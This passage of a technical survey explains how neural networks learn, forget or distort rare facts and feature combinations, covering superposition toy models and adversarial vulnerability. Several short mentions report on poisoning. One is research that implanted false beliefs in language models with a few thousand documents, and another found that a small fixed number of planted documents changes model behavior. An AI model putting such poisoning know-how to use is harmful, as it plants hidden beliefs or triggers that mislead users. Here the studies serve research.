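| 1 billion | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.00008 ± 0.02 |

In the 1-billion-parameter model, ordinary text barely overlapped with the task direction, and the batches that contained the task stood out. In the 20-million-parameter model, ordinary text overlapped with the task direction about as much as the task batches did in the larger model. A steady positive overlap would help the task, but this overlap varied so much that the team attributes it to random collisions.

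Geometry alone explains some of the difference. A neuron in the small model's first layer has 192 inputs, and one in the 1-billion-parameter model has 2,048. If the team compared equal numbers of neurons, random directions would overlap about 3.3 times as much in the small model, which is not far from the measured ratio of 4.5 between the spreads. So interference can be strong in the small model even if it has learned nothing unusual. The model may have too few dimensions to keep unrelated gradients from overlapping.

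### How much size helps

Forgetting of this kind also occurs in ordinary training. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) compared an OLMo 2 model that had seen one copy of certain documents with a model that hadn't. Checkpoints saved every 1,000 updates showed each document's trace appearing and then mostly fading, even though both models read identical text after the copy. At the end of training, documents from early in the run had left as strong a trace as documents from late in the run, because two effects canceled out. The early traces had more time to fade, but the late documents had arrived when the learning rate was low.

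Whether a larger model would have kept more depends partly on how close the smaller one was to its capacity. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 6 million parameters on English, using about 17,000 tokens per parameter, and then on Spanish. It could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English, whereas a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter had enough spare capacity for both. On 210 billion tokens, the smallest OLMo model would have seen about 30,000 tokens per parameter and the largest about 45. The smallest was therefore probably close to its capacity, which is when one would expect performance on rare tasks to suffer most.

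But Marek and colleagues also found that replay, or mixing old material into the new, reduced forgetting much more than increasing model size did. A model with 2 million parameters learned four arithmetic and sorting tasks one after the other and lost the earlier ones completely. When the researchers mixed in examples of the earlier tasks that the model had generated, it forgot none of them. This agrees with the retention experiment, because replay shortens the gap between examples. The result also means that a small model's failure on a rare task isn't always due to a lack of capacity.

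Some evidence suggests that larger models do not always forget less. *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent relation between a model's size and the abilities it lost in post-training, the further training that adapts it for use. Smaller models lost more of their ability to handle citations, but for most other abilities the pattern varied with the training method. Post-training often rewards new behavior directly, so a model can lose an old ability even when it has room to keep it. The argument that larger models forget less is more convincing for pretraining, where common and rare tasks stay in the same mixture throughout.

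Larger models also do better on rare material after training is finished, but the improvement can take many more parameters. Smith and colleagues asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the works existed and were relevant. The median paper that Llama 3.1 cited correctly had 2,419 citations for the version with 8 billion parameters and 806 for the version with 405 billion, so the larger version could recall more obscure papers. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million published works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need around 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the school dropout topic.

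Increasing the frequency of a rare task in the training data may be cheaper than training a larger model, as The Decoder notes. The OLMo runs, in which the team controlled the frequency directly, are better evidence on this point than the correlational study of references by Smith and colleagues. In the formula that Smith and colleagues fitted, making a model ten times larger improves recall as much as having well over a thousand times as many published works on a topic, which seems to favor larger models. But most new papers on a topic add facts instead of repeating old ones, so the number of works is a poor measure of how often any one reference recurs. Larger models also often have better training data.

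### Combinations that never recur

The OLMo frequencies give a rough idea of which rare coincidences a larger model might handle. Two independent features that are each active once in 1,000 tokens coincide about four times in one of these batches. That rate is between the frequencies at which model size made little difference and the frequency at which small models fell behind. Three such features coincide once in about 240 batches, which is 24 times rarer than the rarest frequency the team tested. Larger models may well learn these three-feature coincidences too, but nobody has shown it with this method.

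A combination that never occurs in training has zero utility, so a model of any width allocates no capacity to it. If a combination occurs once, a large model may retain some trace of it, but there is no second example to strengthen that trace.

Yet the larger OLMo models correctly answered pairs that had never occurred in training, because they had learned the order of the tokens from thousands of other pairs. Size can therefore help with a combination absent from training when it lets the model learn a rule that covers the combination, but the rule has to recur in other training examples.

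Whether a model learns such a rule depends on which combinations it sees, often more than on its size. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, found that image models handled new combinations of familiar concepts when their training data covered many different combinations, and that more data without this variety was not enough. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) similarly assumes, in its model of how skills accumulate, that repeating the same text creates no new rare skills, so the amount of distinct text, along with model size, limits what a language model can learn.

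*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) studied artificial tasks in which a model has to apply several lookups to reach an answer. For a task with three lookups in a row, the number of training examples needed to get all the new combinations right grew as the number of tokens raised to the power 2.58, so doubling the number of tokens required about six times as many examples. The model's size and design had little effect on this rate.

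*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) trained models to answer questions that combine two facts, such as who the mother of someone's boss is. Each fact also appeared in a separate, simple question. The models could answer combined questions they had never seen if each fact had appeared in the same position in other combined questions. When the researchers kept a fact out of that position throughout training, the models failed unless they could write out the intermediate step, even though they had learned the fact itself. In most cases, larger models had a wider performance gap between trained and new questions.

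## Facts seen only a few times

A rare fact is in one respect harder to learn than a rare task, because no rule connects it to anything else. The OLMo models could work out new comparisons from other pairs, but a model can learn where a particular person works only from text that states it. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) measured how many times a model has to see such text, and how that number changes when training uses less precise arithmetic.

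Developers train models with low-precision numbers because it is faster and cheaper. The common BF16 format stores each number in 16 bits. FP4 formats use 4 bits, which allow at most 16 values, although blocks of numbers share a scaling factor that extends the range. Developers usually accept such a format if the loss stays about the same. Lu and Zhang asked whether a model with nearly the same loss had also learned the same rare facts.

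They invented people with six attributes each, such as birth date, university and employer, and generated short biographies with varied wording. They divided the people evenly into nine groups, whose biographies appeared 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 times. After training, they gave each model the beginning of a sentence about a person and checked whether it continued with the right attribute. Some models trained only on biographies. Others trained on a billion tokens of web text, 7 percent of which was biographies. The table compares NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, with BF16.

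| Effect of 4-bit training | Biographies only | Biographies in web text |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in validation loss | 0.5% | 2% |
| Extra exposures needed for the same recall | 32% | 52% |
| The same, with 16-bit arithmetic in the test | 26% | 30% |

A fact in web text that takes 20 exposures to learn with 16-bit training would therefore take about 30 with 4-bit training. Some of the difference comes from rounding during the test, as the last row shows, but without that rounding, most of the difference remains for biographies alone and more than half remains for web text. The web-text result applies mainly to facts with about 10 to 100 exposures, because models trained in either format rarely learned facts with eight or fewer.

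The loss hardly reflects this damage because it weights each fact by its frequency. In the biography-only runs, 4-bit training raised the loss on the attributes by 0.67 to 0.85 nats for people who appeared one to four times, and by at most 0.07 nats for those who appeared 32 times or more. But the most frequent group supplied half of the biographies, while people who appeared one to four times supplied only 1.4 percent. The average increase was therefore 0.32 nats with all facts weighted equally, but only 0.04 nats with facts weighted by frequency. In the web-text runs, the validation text contained none of the biographies, so the loss on that text couldn't directly measure whether the model had learned them.

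### Noise in the update

Rounding to 4 bits adds errors to the gradient. When Lu and Zhang rounded only in the backward pass, the part of each training step that computes the gradients, the loss rose by 0.1 percent but the model needed 13 percent more exposures. They then replaced the rounding with random noise of the same size and shape. This noise averages to zero, so it left the expected gradient unchanged, but the model still needed 11 percent more exposures. The frequency-times-size argument describes only the expected gradient, so it can't explain this increase.

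Part of the explanation is that Adam divides each update by $\sqrt{v}$, where $v$ is a running average of the squared gradient. Noise with a mean square of $s^2$ raises this divisor to $\sqrt{v+s^2}$, so each exposure moves the weights less. If $s^2$ equals $v$, an exposure has about 71 percent of its usual effect. The noise also enters the update, so it moves the weights randomly and can obscure the weak signal from a few exposures.

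Lu and Zhang separated these effects by adding noise, at twice the strength of the rounding error, to one of Adam's two averages at a time. Noise in the divisor acted like a lower learning rate, and its harm faded as training continued. Noise in the update caused about two thirds of the total harm, which didn't fade and was greater for rarer facts. It had no measurable effect on learning about people who appeared 64 times, but learning about those who appeared twice took about 30 percent more exposures. A higher learning rate didn't help, probably because it enlarges both the signal and the noise.

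As a further check, they measured the gradients of 96 facts with 4 to 16 exposures in 16-bit models and used them to predict how much harm 17 formats and noise settings would do. The predicted order was almost right (rank correlation 0.96), but the predictions underestimated the harm from small errors.

The largest model in the study had fewer than 100 million parameters, and no run used more than a billion tokens. Lu and Zhang also simulated the 4-bit arithmetic and used only one optimizer. Full 4-bit training adds systematic errors as well as noise, so the two-thirds share may not apply to it. Lu and Zhang cite a 12-billion-parameter model that Nvidia trained in 4-bit on 10 trillion tokens, with a loss close to that of 8-bit training. But a similar loss is weak evidence about rare facts, and nobody has measured the effect on them at that scale.

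### Rare examples can have large gradients

This supports the weak-gradient explanation, but a serious objection is that a rare example can have a much larger gradient than a common one. The gradient at the output is close to 1 when the model gave the correct token almost no probability, but only 0.001 when it gave that token a probability of 99.9 percent. One badly predicted example can therefore contribute as much gradient as 1,000 well-predicted ones, and this difference grows as the model learns the common material.

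Ordinary text limits the advantage because it is never fully predictable. Common tokens keep producing gradients even when the model's probabilities are right. These gradients average out over many minibatches, but within a single minibatch they add the same kind of noise that slowed learning in the 4-bit experiments.

In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to tell cars from trucks. They used learning rates at the edge of stability, about as large as training can tolerate without diverging. Under cross-entropy loss, gradients from confidently classified images nearly vanished, and a few mislabeled images, which the network still predicted badly, benefited most from training at this edge.

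In another test, with squared-error loss, the researchers made 50 images unusual by shifting them all in the same direction. These images benefited too, but the advantage largely disappeared when the researchers shifted each one equally far in a random direction. Rare examples seem to need consistent gradients as well as large ones. However, the networks processed all 10,000 images at every step, and the effect weakened with more classes, so it may be much smaller in a language model.

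### Why one-off examples are worth fitting

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proved that in some cases a learner can be as accurate as possible only if it fits examples that appear just once, even though any such example could be mislabeled or an outlier.

Feldman treats a class like "bird" as a mixture of subpopulations, such as species seen from particular angles. In a dataset of $n$ examples, some subpopulations will appear exactly once. Suppose the learner can't infer the label of such an example from the rest of the data. Remembering the label is useful if the subpopulation has a frequency of around $1/n$, because similar examples will turn up often enough, but it achieves almost nothing if the subpopulation is far rarer. The learner can't tell these cases apart from a single example, so it has to remember the label in both cases.

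Every one-off example that the learner gets wrong adds to its expected error:

$$\text{expected error} \ge \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 \times \text{expected number of one-off examples it gets wrong},$$

where $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. Feldman works this out for 50,000 items whose frequencies are proportional to 1/rank, and a dataset of 50,000 examples. There $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$, or one in 106,000, which is about five times the frequency of the rarest item. Around 17 percent of the examples appear once. A learner that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the lowest possible one, which is about 15 percent with ten equally common labels.

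Feldman counts a label as memorized if the model gets it right after training on the example but probably wouldn't have without that training. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) reports that image classifiers memorize examples in this sense, and that this significantly improves their accuracy on visually similar test images. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare items can also help a model handle new combinations of them.

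The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that it is unclear how far results like this theorem extend beyond the data distributions they assume. The theorem also describes what an accurate learner does but does not show that gradient descent will do it in the time available. Image classifiers usually train on their dataset many times, so a one-off image can produce dozens of updates. A language model trains on most of its pretraining text only once or a few times, so experiments on language models are better evidence of how many repeats a fact needs.

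### How many repeats a fact needs

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, inserted passages about invented subjects into the training data of OLMo models. Each passage raised the probability of its facts within a few steps, but the gain faded as training continued on other text. They infer a "learnability threshold", an interval between exposures beyond which the gain disappears each time and the model never learns the fact, however long training lasts. Cutting the minibatch to a sixteenth of its size made the estimated threshold dozens of times shorter.

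Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, planted texts up to 256 times in the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. A single copy of a test question raised accuracy on three benchmarks. With 16 copies of a biography, the larger model filled in a missing detail almost perfectly when given the rest of the biography, but did much worse when given only the person's name. The same number of copies had less effect in 500 billion tokens of training text than in 100 billion. A smaller model given the texts only in the first quarter of training had forgotten them by the end.

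In other experiments, models needed far more exposures to learn a fact. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports that in 360-million-parameter models, accuracy on invented facts rose steeply over the first 300 exposures and leveled off near 1,000. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which a 70-million-parameter model was trained on each of 320,000 biographies about 3,000 times and still recalled almost nothing.

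Rare gradients are an unlikely explanation for that last case, because biographies made up a fifth of the training text. Gu and colleagues attribute the failure to limited capacity. The model lowered its loss more by using its parameters for web text, much as the narrow linear network used its width for common features. Randomly removing some biographies made each remaining one more frequent, and models then memorized significantly more biographies in total.

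Early exposures may also teach less than later ones. To learn a fact about a person, a model needs a way to connect the person's name to the place in the text where it predicts the attribute. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) found that models first learned how common each attribute was, then stopped improving for a while. This plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. It disappeared when the researchers gave a new model a trained model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens. If a model sees a fact only before such patterns form, it probably learns little from those exposures.

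How a fact is worded in training also matters. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) found that models trained on one repeated statement often gave approximately right answers to new questions, but their accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points lower when the answer had to be exact. Varied examples made the facts easier to use. Facts that contradict what a model already knows are probably even harder to learn. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), implanting a false fact in a trained model typically took 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

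### Learning the wrong thing from one example

Networks can learn some associations, including unwanted ones, from far fewer examples. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a fixed pattern, such as a patch of random noise, to a few training images from one class. One to three such images among at least 50,000 were enough for the network to associate the pattern with the class. Adding the pattern to test images often made the network give that class a much higher probability. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed, so a standard test would have missed the problem.

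Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, found something similar in language models. After learning a text that associated joy with the color vermilion, a model also described sand and polluted water as vermilion. This spillover was strongest when the model had assigned the keyword a probability below about one in 1,000 before learning the text. The relationship was already visible after three presentations, spaced 20 minibatches apart. This supports the view that surprising examples have large effects, although each minibatch contained only eight texts, so the new text had a far larger share of the gradient than it would have in pretraining. In 2025, researchers also found that a small, roughly constant number of planted documents could change the behavior of language models of very different sizes.

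Two differences help explain why three images can teach an association when a biography can take hundreds of exposures. Yang and colleagues' pattern appeared nowhere else in the training data, so no other image contradicted the association. The pattern also only had to shift the network's choice among ten classes, whereas recalling a birth date means choosing one out of thousands. A few examples can therefore be enough if they are consistent and little else in the data contradicts them.

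By contrast, a model gets no direct training signal about a combination absent from its training data. (The share of facts seen exactly once can help estimate how common such unseen facts are.) Learning a rare example can even cause errors on absent combinations. In the image experiment, the pattern appeared on zeros during training but never on sevens, so nothing taught the network to ignore it on a seven.

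Wei and colleagues found a similar effect with WinoGrande, a test built from pairs of nearly identical sentences in which a small change reverses the answer. Models that had seen one sentence of a pair in training did worse on the other than on sentences from pairs they had never seen. They had learned the answer to the first sentence but applied it too broadly. Training on both sentences would probably have corrected this, because the models could then have learned which detail changes the answer.

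## Why a network lets rare features interfere

A network can learn two features well and still fail when both are active at once. The linear networks described earlier didn't have enough width for every feature, so they left out those with the least utility. A nonlinear network can instead store the extra features in superposition, with some interference between them. Most of the resulting error occurs on inputs where several overlapping features are active together. If such inputs are rare enough, this error adds less to the average loss than leaving the features out would, so training favors superposition.

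### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in a small network that compresses a list of numbers into a shorter list and then tries to restore it. The input $x$ contains one number per feature. Each number is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

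$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b).$$

The compressed list $h$ has fewer numbers than there are features, and column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction of feature $i$. To read a feature, the network projects $h$ back onto that feature's direction, adds a bias $b_i$ and applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss is the squared error on each feature, weighted by an importance $I_i$:

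$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2.$$

If only feature $j$ is active, with a value of 1, it adds $W_i \cdot W_j$ to the reading of feature $i$. This is the interference of $j$ with $i$, and it is zero if the directions $W_i$ and $W_j$ are at right angles.

Elhage and colleagues trained such networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When every feature was active on every input, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was active on 20 percent of inputs, it stored four features as two pairs of opposites. At 10 percent, it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

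Sparsity lets a network represent more features, but the network can still leave out a feature that is much rarer than the others. In another experiment, five equally important features formed a regular pentagon when each was active on 5 percent of inputs. When the researchers made one of them about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best solution changed to two pairs of opposites, without the rare feature.

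### What sharing a dimension costs

The reason for sharing is easiest to see with two equally important features and one dimension. Suppose each feature is active with probability $p$, independently of the other. If the network drops one feature and always reads it as zero, the average loss is $p/3$, because the square of a random value between 0 and 1 averages 1/3. (Guessing the feature's average value instead would lower this very slightly.)

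The network can also store the features as opposites, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$. If only the first is active, at 0.8, it reads 0.8, and the second reads −0.8, which ReLU turns into the correct answer, 0. If the second is also active, at 0.5, then $h$ is 0.3. The first feature now reads 0.3 and the second reads 0, so both readings are too low by 0.5, the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two random values averages 1/6, and there are two readings, so the loss is

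$$p^2\left(\tfrac{1}{6}+\tfrac{1}{6}\right) = \frac{p^2}{3}.$$

When $p$ is 0.01, dropping a feature adds about 0.0033 to the loss, while sharing adds 0.000033, which is 100 times less. All of the remaining loss comes from the one input in 10,000 on which both features are active. Only these rare inputs produce a gradient that could correct the errors, while training on the far more frequent inputs with one active feature keeps the sharing in place.

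More training on the same mixture wouldn't help. If both features have a value of 1, $h$ is 0, just as when neither is active, so nothing computed from $h$ can distinguish the two cases. Correcting the error requires another dimension or worse performance on more common inputs. Elhage and colleagues point out that even with unlimited sparse data, the best network would still use superposition.

The calculation depends on ReLU. Without it, a feature active alone with a value of 1 would make its opposite read as −1, and sharing would produce a loss of $2p/3$, twice the loss from dropping a feature. This is why the linear version of the model never stored more features than it had dimensions, however sparse the features were.

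Sharing is worthwhile even for a feature that matters very little. If the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance $I$, dropping the second gives a loss of $Ip/3$, while sharing gives a loss of $(1+I)p^2/6$. With $p = 0.01$, sharing gives the lower loss as long as the second feature is at least about 1/200 as important as the first.

When two features differ in frequency, interference affects the rarer one in a larger share of its occurrences. If a rare feature has frequency $p$ and a common one has frequency $q$, sharing adds $pq/3$ to the loss, so how much it reduces the loss compared with dropping the rare feature depends on how rare the other feature is. Suppose the rare feature is active once in 10,000 inputs and the common one once in ten. The network makes errors on the rare feature in 10 percent of its occurrences but on the common one in only 0.01 percent, so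 a test of the common feature would hardly detect the problem.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that rare features are good candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical features may need cleaner directions. Training tends to give frequent features such directions, but it probably doesn't do so for a safety-critical feature that is rare.

Average measures of quality also hide this failure. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the same arrangement with features that are either on or off. At $p = 0.01$, reading with ReLU recovers about 99 percent of each feature's variance, while the best linear reading recovers 50 percent. But when both features are on, the ReLU version always reads both as off.

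### A reading for a feature that is absent

Representing features as opposite directions makes the network miss features that are present, and the pentagon can also make it output a feature that is absent. The pentagon's five features, numbered 1 to 5 around the circle, have directions of length 1, with neighbors 72 degrees apart. A lone feature with a value of 1 therefore gives each neighbor a false reading of $\cos 72° = 0.309$. The other two features are 144 degrees away and get −0.809, which ReLU sets to 0. A bias of −0.309 cancels the neighbors' false readings but also lowers the correct reading from 1 to 0.691.

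Now suppose features 1 and 3 are both active with a value of 1:

| Feature | True value | Reading before the bias | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 − 0.809 = 0.191 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.309 + 0.309 = 0.618 | 0.309 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 − 0.809 = 0.191 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.309 − 0.809 = −0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.309 − 0.809 = −0.5 | 0 |

The network outputs only feature 2, which is absent, and misses both features that are present. The exact bias doesn't matter much. Even with no bias, the reading is 0.618 for feature 2 and 0.191 for each active feature. In the pentagons that Elhage and colleagues trained, the bias was only slightly negative, and the directions were longer to make up for it.

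The directions of features 1 and 3 add up to 0.618 times the direction of feature 2. When both are active, the two numbers in $h$ are therefore the same as if feature 2 were active alone with a value of 0.618. If each feature is active on 1 percent of inputs, feature 2 is active alone almost 100 times as often as features 1 and 3 are active together. Reporting feature 2 is therefore a good guess on average, but it is wrong when features 1 and 3 are both active.

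Some pairs of features can be active together without causing an error. If features 1 and 2 are both active with a value of 1, both readings are exactly 1, because each neighbor adds as much to the other's reading as the bias subtracts, and the other readings are 0. Of the ten possible pairs, the five pairs of neighbors are read correctly when both values are 1, and the other five produce a false reading. If each feature is active on 1 percent of inputs, both features in a non-neighboring pair are active on about one in 2,000 inputs. If the values are random, the false reading appears only when the two values add up to more than 1, which happens half the time.

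Other arrangements produce different errors. Shi and colleagues describe three features spaced 120 degrees apart, which the network recovers perfectly when only one is active. When two are active with a value of 1, the network outputs 0.5 for each, so it identifies the right features but underestimates their values. When all three are active with the same value, their directions cancel out and the network detects none of them.

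### How many features can share

Larger networks can gain much more from superposition than these examples suggest. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves bounds on the gain for a similar model with $d$ hidden dimensions. The model raises each reading to an odd power $m$ instead of applying ReLU. With $m = 3$, interference of 0.3 shrinks to 0.027, while a correct reading of 1 stays at 1.

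They measured how much of the loss the best network can remove, compared with one that outputs only zeros. Without superposition, the amount is of order $pd$. With superposition, it is of order

$$p\,d^{\,m}$$

if there are more than $d^m$ features and $p$ is at most about $1/d^m$. With ten dimensions and $m = 3$, that is 1,000$p$ instead of 10$p$, ignoring constant factors, as if ten dimensions could hold roughly 1,000 features. The condition on $p$ then means that on average no more than about one of these 1,000 features is active at a time. For more frequent features the upper and lower bounds move apart, and simulations with 10 and 15 dimensions didn't settle where the truth lies. The proof also assumes that values are as often negative as positive and that the model has no bias, so it doesn't directly cover the ReLU network.

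The pentagon probably exaggerates how much damage a single pair of features can do in a language model. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give the example of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which has 4,096 dimensions for more than 128,000 tokens. By a classical result known as the Welch bound, at least one pair among $n$ directions of length 1 in $d$ dimensions must have an overlap of

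$$\sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d(n-1)}}$$

or more. For Llama 3's tokens this comes to 0.015, compared with the overlaps of 0.309 and 0.809 in the pentagon. If all overlaps were about that small, two coinciding features would add at most 0.03 to the reading of a third. Interference from unrelated features grows roughly with the square root of their number, so it would take about 400 of them, all at full strength, to produce a typical false reading of 0.3.

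However, a network can lower its loss by spreading feature directions unevenly, giving some pairs large overlaps and others none, depending on which features occur together. When two features with a large overlap do occur together, they interfere much more than the average overlap suggests.

### Features that take turns

Two features can interfere in two ways. In alternating interference, the features are never active together, so the network only has to avoid mistaking one for the other. In simultaneous interference, they can be active together, so the network also has to recognize both at once. Stevinson and colleagues credit this distinction to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023).

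If a network stores two features as opposites in one dimension, the training loss is one third of the probability that both are active, whatever the correlation between them. If they never coincide in training, the loss is zero, however large the network's error on the combination.

Gurnee and colleagues looked for both kinds of feature in Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They expected to find superposition among word sequences, because only one two-token sequence can end at any point in a text. These sequences can therefore share neurons with little interference, even though there are far more sequences than neurons.

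The researchers tested 21 compounds such as "social security". For each, they found neurons that responded to the compound but not to other sequences containing just one of its words. On a larger body of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated sequences. No single neuron identified "social security" reliably, but the summed activations of three of them separated it almost perfectly from everything else the researchers observed.

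This is good evidence of superposition in real language models, but that superposition is mostly harmless. Two different two-token sequences can't end at the same position in a text, so a network never has to detect both there.

Features of the wider context, such as "this text is French" or "this is code in the Go language", can be active alongside many others. Gurnee and colleagues therefore expected them to be harder to superpose, and also important enough to have their own neurons. They found neurons that seemed to respond to just one context. Switching off a French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8 percent in the smallest model but only 0.2 percent in the largest. They warn that such a neuron might also respond to a very rare feature, which random samples of text would probably not reveal.

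### When features are correlated

The calculation so far mostly assumes that features are independent. Correlations, such as the one between "December" and "Christmas", change both how much error results from sharing and the best way to share.

Suppose two features are each active on 1 percent of inputs, and the network has one dimension for them. It can drop one, store them in opposite directions, or merge them, so that its estimate of each is half the sum of both values. The table compares the average loss for these options.

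| How often the second feature is active when the first is | Drop one | Store as opposites | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.0033 | 0 | 0.0033 |
| 1% (independent) | 0.0033 | 0.000033 | 0.0033 |
| 50% | 0.0033 | 0.0017 | 0.0021 |
| Always | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.0008 |

Storing the features as opposites gives the lowest loss even when they are fairly strongly correlated. Merging them gives a lower loss only if one accompanies the other more than about 57 percent of the time. The network then outputs both features at half strength when only one is active, so the errors now occur in the rare case where the features appear apart.

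Elhage and colleagues saw a similar order of preference in trained networks. Features that were always active together got directions at right angles if there was room. Otherwise the network placed them side by side, and when there was very little room it merged them. Features that were never active together got opposite directions. In one experiment, a network with ten dimensions stored two groups of ten features. The features in each group always occurred together, and their directions were almost at right angles to each other, so nearly all the interference was between groups.

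Training therefore tends to move interference from feature combinations that are common in the data to those that are rare or absent. One possible remedy is to add examples of a combination that causes errors. This should lead the network to separate the two features, but if the network is already full, one of them will probably overlap more with another feature.

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) tested what happens with real correlations. They used Elhage and colleagues' network to compress lists of which words appear in passages of Wikipedia. The features were the 10,000 most frequent words after removing words like "the". Each feature was the presence of a word, so the researchers knew the true features, which nobody does for a language model.

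They found that interference can be useful. The network placed "Christmas" near "December", so the presence of one helped it recover the other. In an extreme case, the network recovered almost nothing of "Beatles" when the word appeared alone, but the surrounding words improved its recovery in 81 percent of the test passages containing it. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and ReLU kept the network from outputting it.

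This means that some interference isn't noise the network has to remove, although the simplest version of the theory assumes all of it is. But rare coincidences are still a problem, because a network that relies on the usual context to recognize a word is likely to miss the word in an unusual one. Prieto and colleagues report that the effect was strongest in networks with few dimensions or with weight decay, which favors features that share directions.

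The independent case is still relevant for many words. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear reading recovered at least half of the variance for the 522 most frequent words. For another 4,073 words, only a nonlinear reading recovered that much, which suggests that the network still depended on filtering out interference for these words. However, the experiment covers only the storage of word lists, and a language model also has to compute with its features.

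### Combinations outside the training data

If training moves interference onto combinations that are missing from the data, a network should be most fragile on inputs that contain them. Elhage and colleagues tested this with adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a network give a wrong answer. Their networks became more than three times as vulnerable as superposition increased, and vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension.

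In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) repeated the experiment with stronger tests. They trained 30 networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, varying how often the features were active. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, but it dropped for a while when the networks stored features in opposite pairs, probably because each feature then has only one other feature that can interfere with it.

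They explain the general trend by the difference between the average and the worst case. Ordinary training keeps interference low on average over the training data, but interference can still be high on an input chosen to activate many overlapping features at once. Fifty features that each add 0.02 to a reading would together add as much as the real feature at full strength. When Gorton and Lewis also trained their networks on adversarial examples, the networks stored fewer features per dimension. In one comparison, average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one.

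Gorton and Lewis's evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet18, is less direct, because nobody can yet adjust superposition in such a network and observe the effect. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into features, and found that these reconstructed activity more accurately in more robust versions of the classifier. In the final stage of the ordinary version, adversarial images activated 2.8 times as many features as normal images under the stronger of two tests, but only 2 percent more under the weaker one. They acknowledge that other causes could also contribute.

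In a study first released in October 2025, Stevinson and colleagues isolated superposition more cleanly. Their small networks had to decide which of several classes had the most evidence in the input, so the researchers could calculate the correct answer after any change to that input. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, it stored the classes at right angles, and the researchers found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts. When a network had fewer dimensions than classes, they found many, and the changes to the input closely matched those predicted from the overlaps between classes.

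Correlations in the data also determined whether different networks had the same weaknesses. An adversarial example for one network fooled another 5 percent of the time when features were independent, and 98 percent of the time when strong correlations forced the networks to arrange their features in nearly the same way. If the same applies to language models, those trained on similar text may fail on some of the same rare combinations, and comparing their answers would be a poor way to detect these errors.

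Stevinson and colleagues compared how much classes overlapped in the last layer of ten-class image classifiers with how adversarial changes affected the other classes. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer before the output had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. The two-dimensional classifiers were also much less accurate, at 59 percent rather than 89 percent. In a second type of classifier, whose accuracy varied less, interference also increased with fewer dimensions. The researchers conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial vulnerability, but vulnerability can also arise without it.

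These experiments are only indirect evidence about ordinary rare coincidences, because an adversarial example can combine many small changes to do the most harm, whereas a coincidence in normal text may involve just two features that happen to be active together. The experiments still show that a network can be accurate on its training distribution and fail on combinations outside it because its features overlap. Whether two features interfere enough to cause a visible mistake depends on their directions and on whether later layers use the distorted feature value.

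Removing superposition can also make a network lose features. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the same set-up of 100 features and 20 dimensions, but made 30 features strong and the other 70 weak. Networks trained on adversarial examples dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity tested, while ordinary training kept all 100 at the two highest sparsities. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, so this clean a split is unlikely in a real network. But a language model made robust in this way might avoid some errors on rare combinations by no longer representing some of the features.

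## A harmful connection found in a small language model

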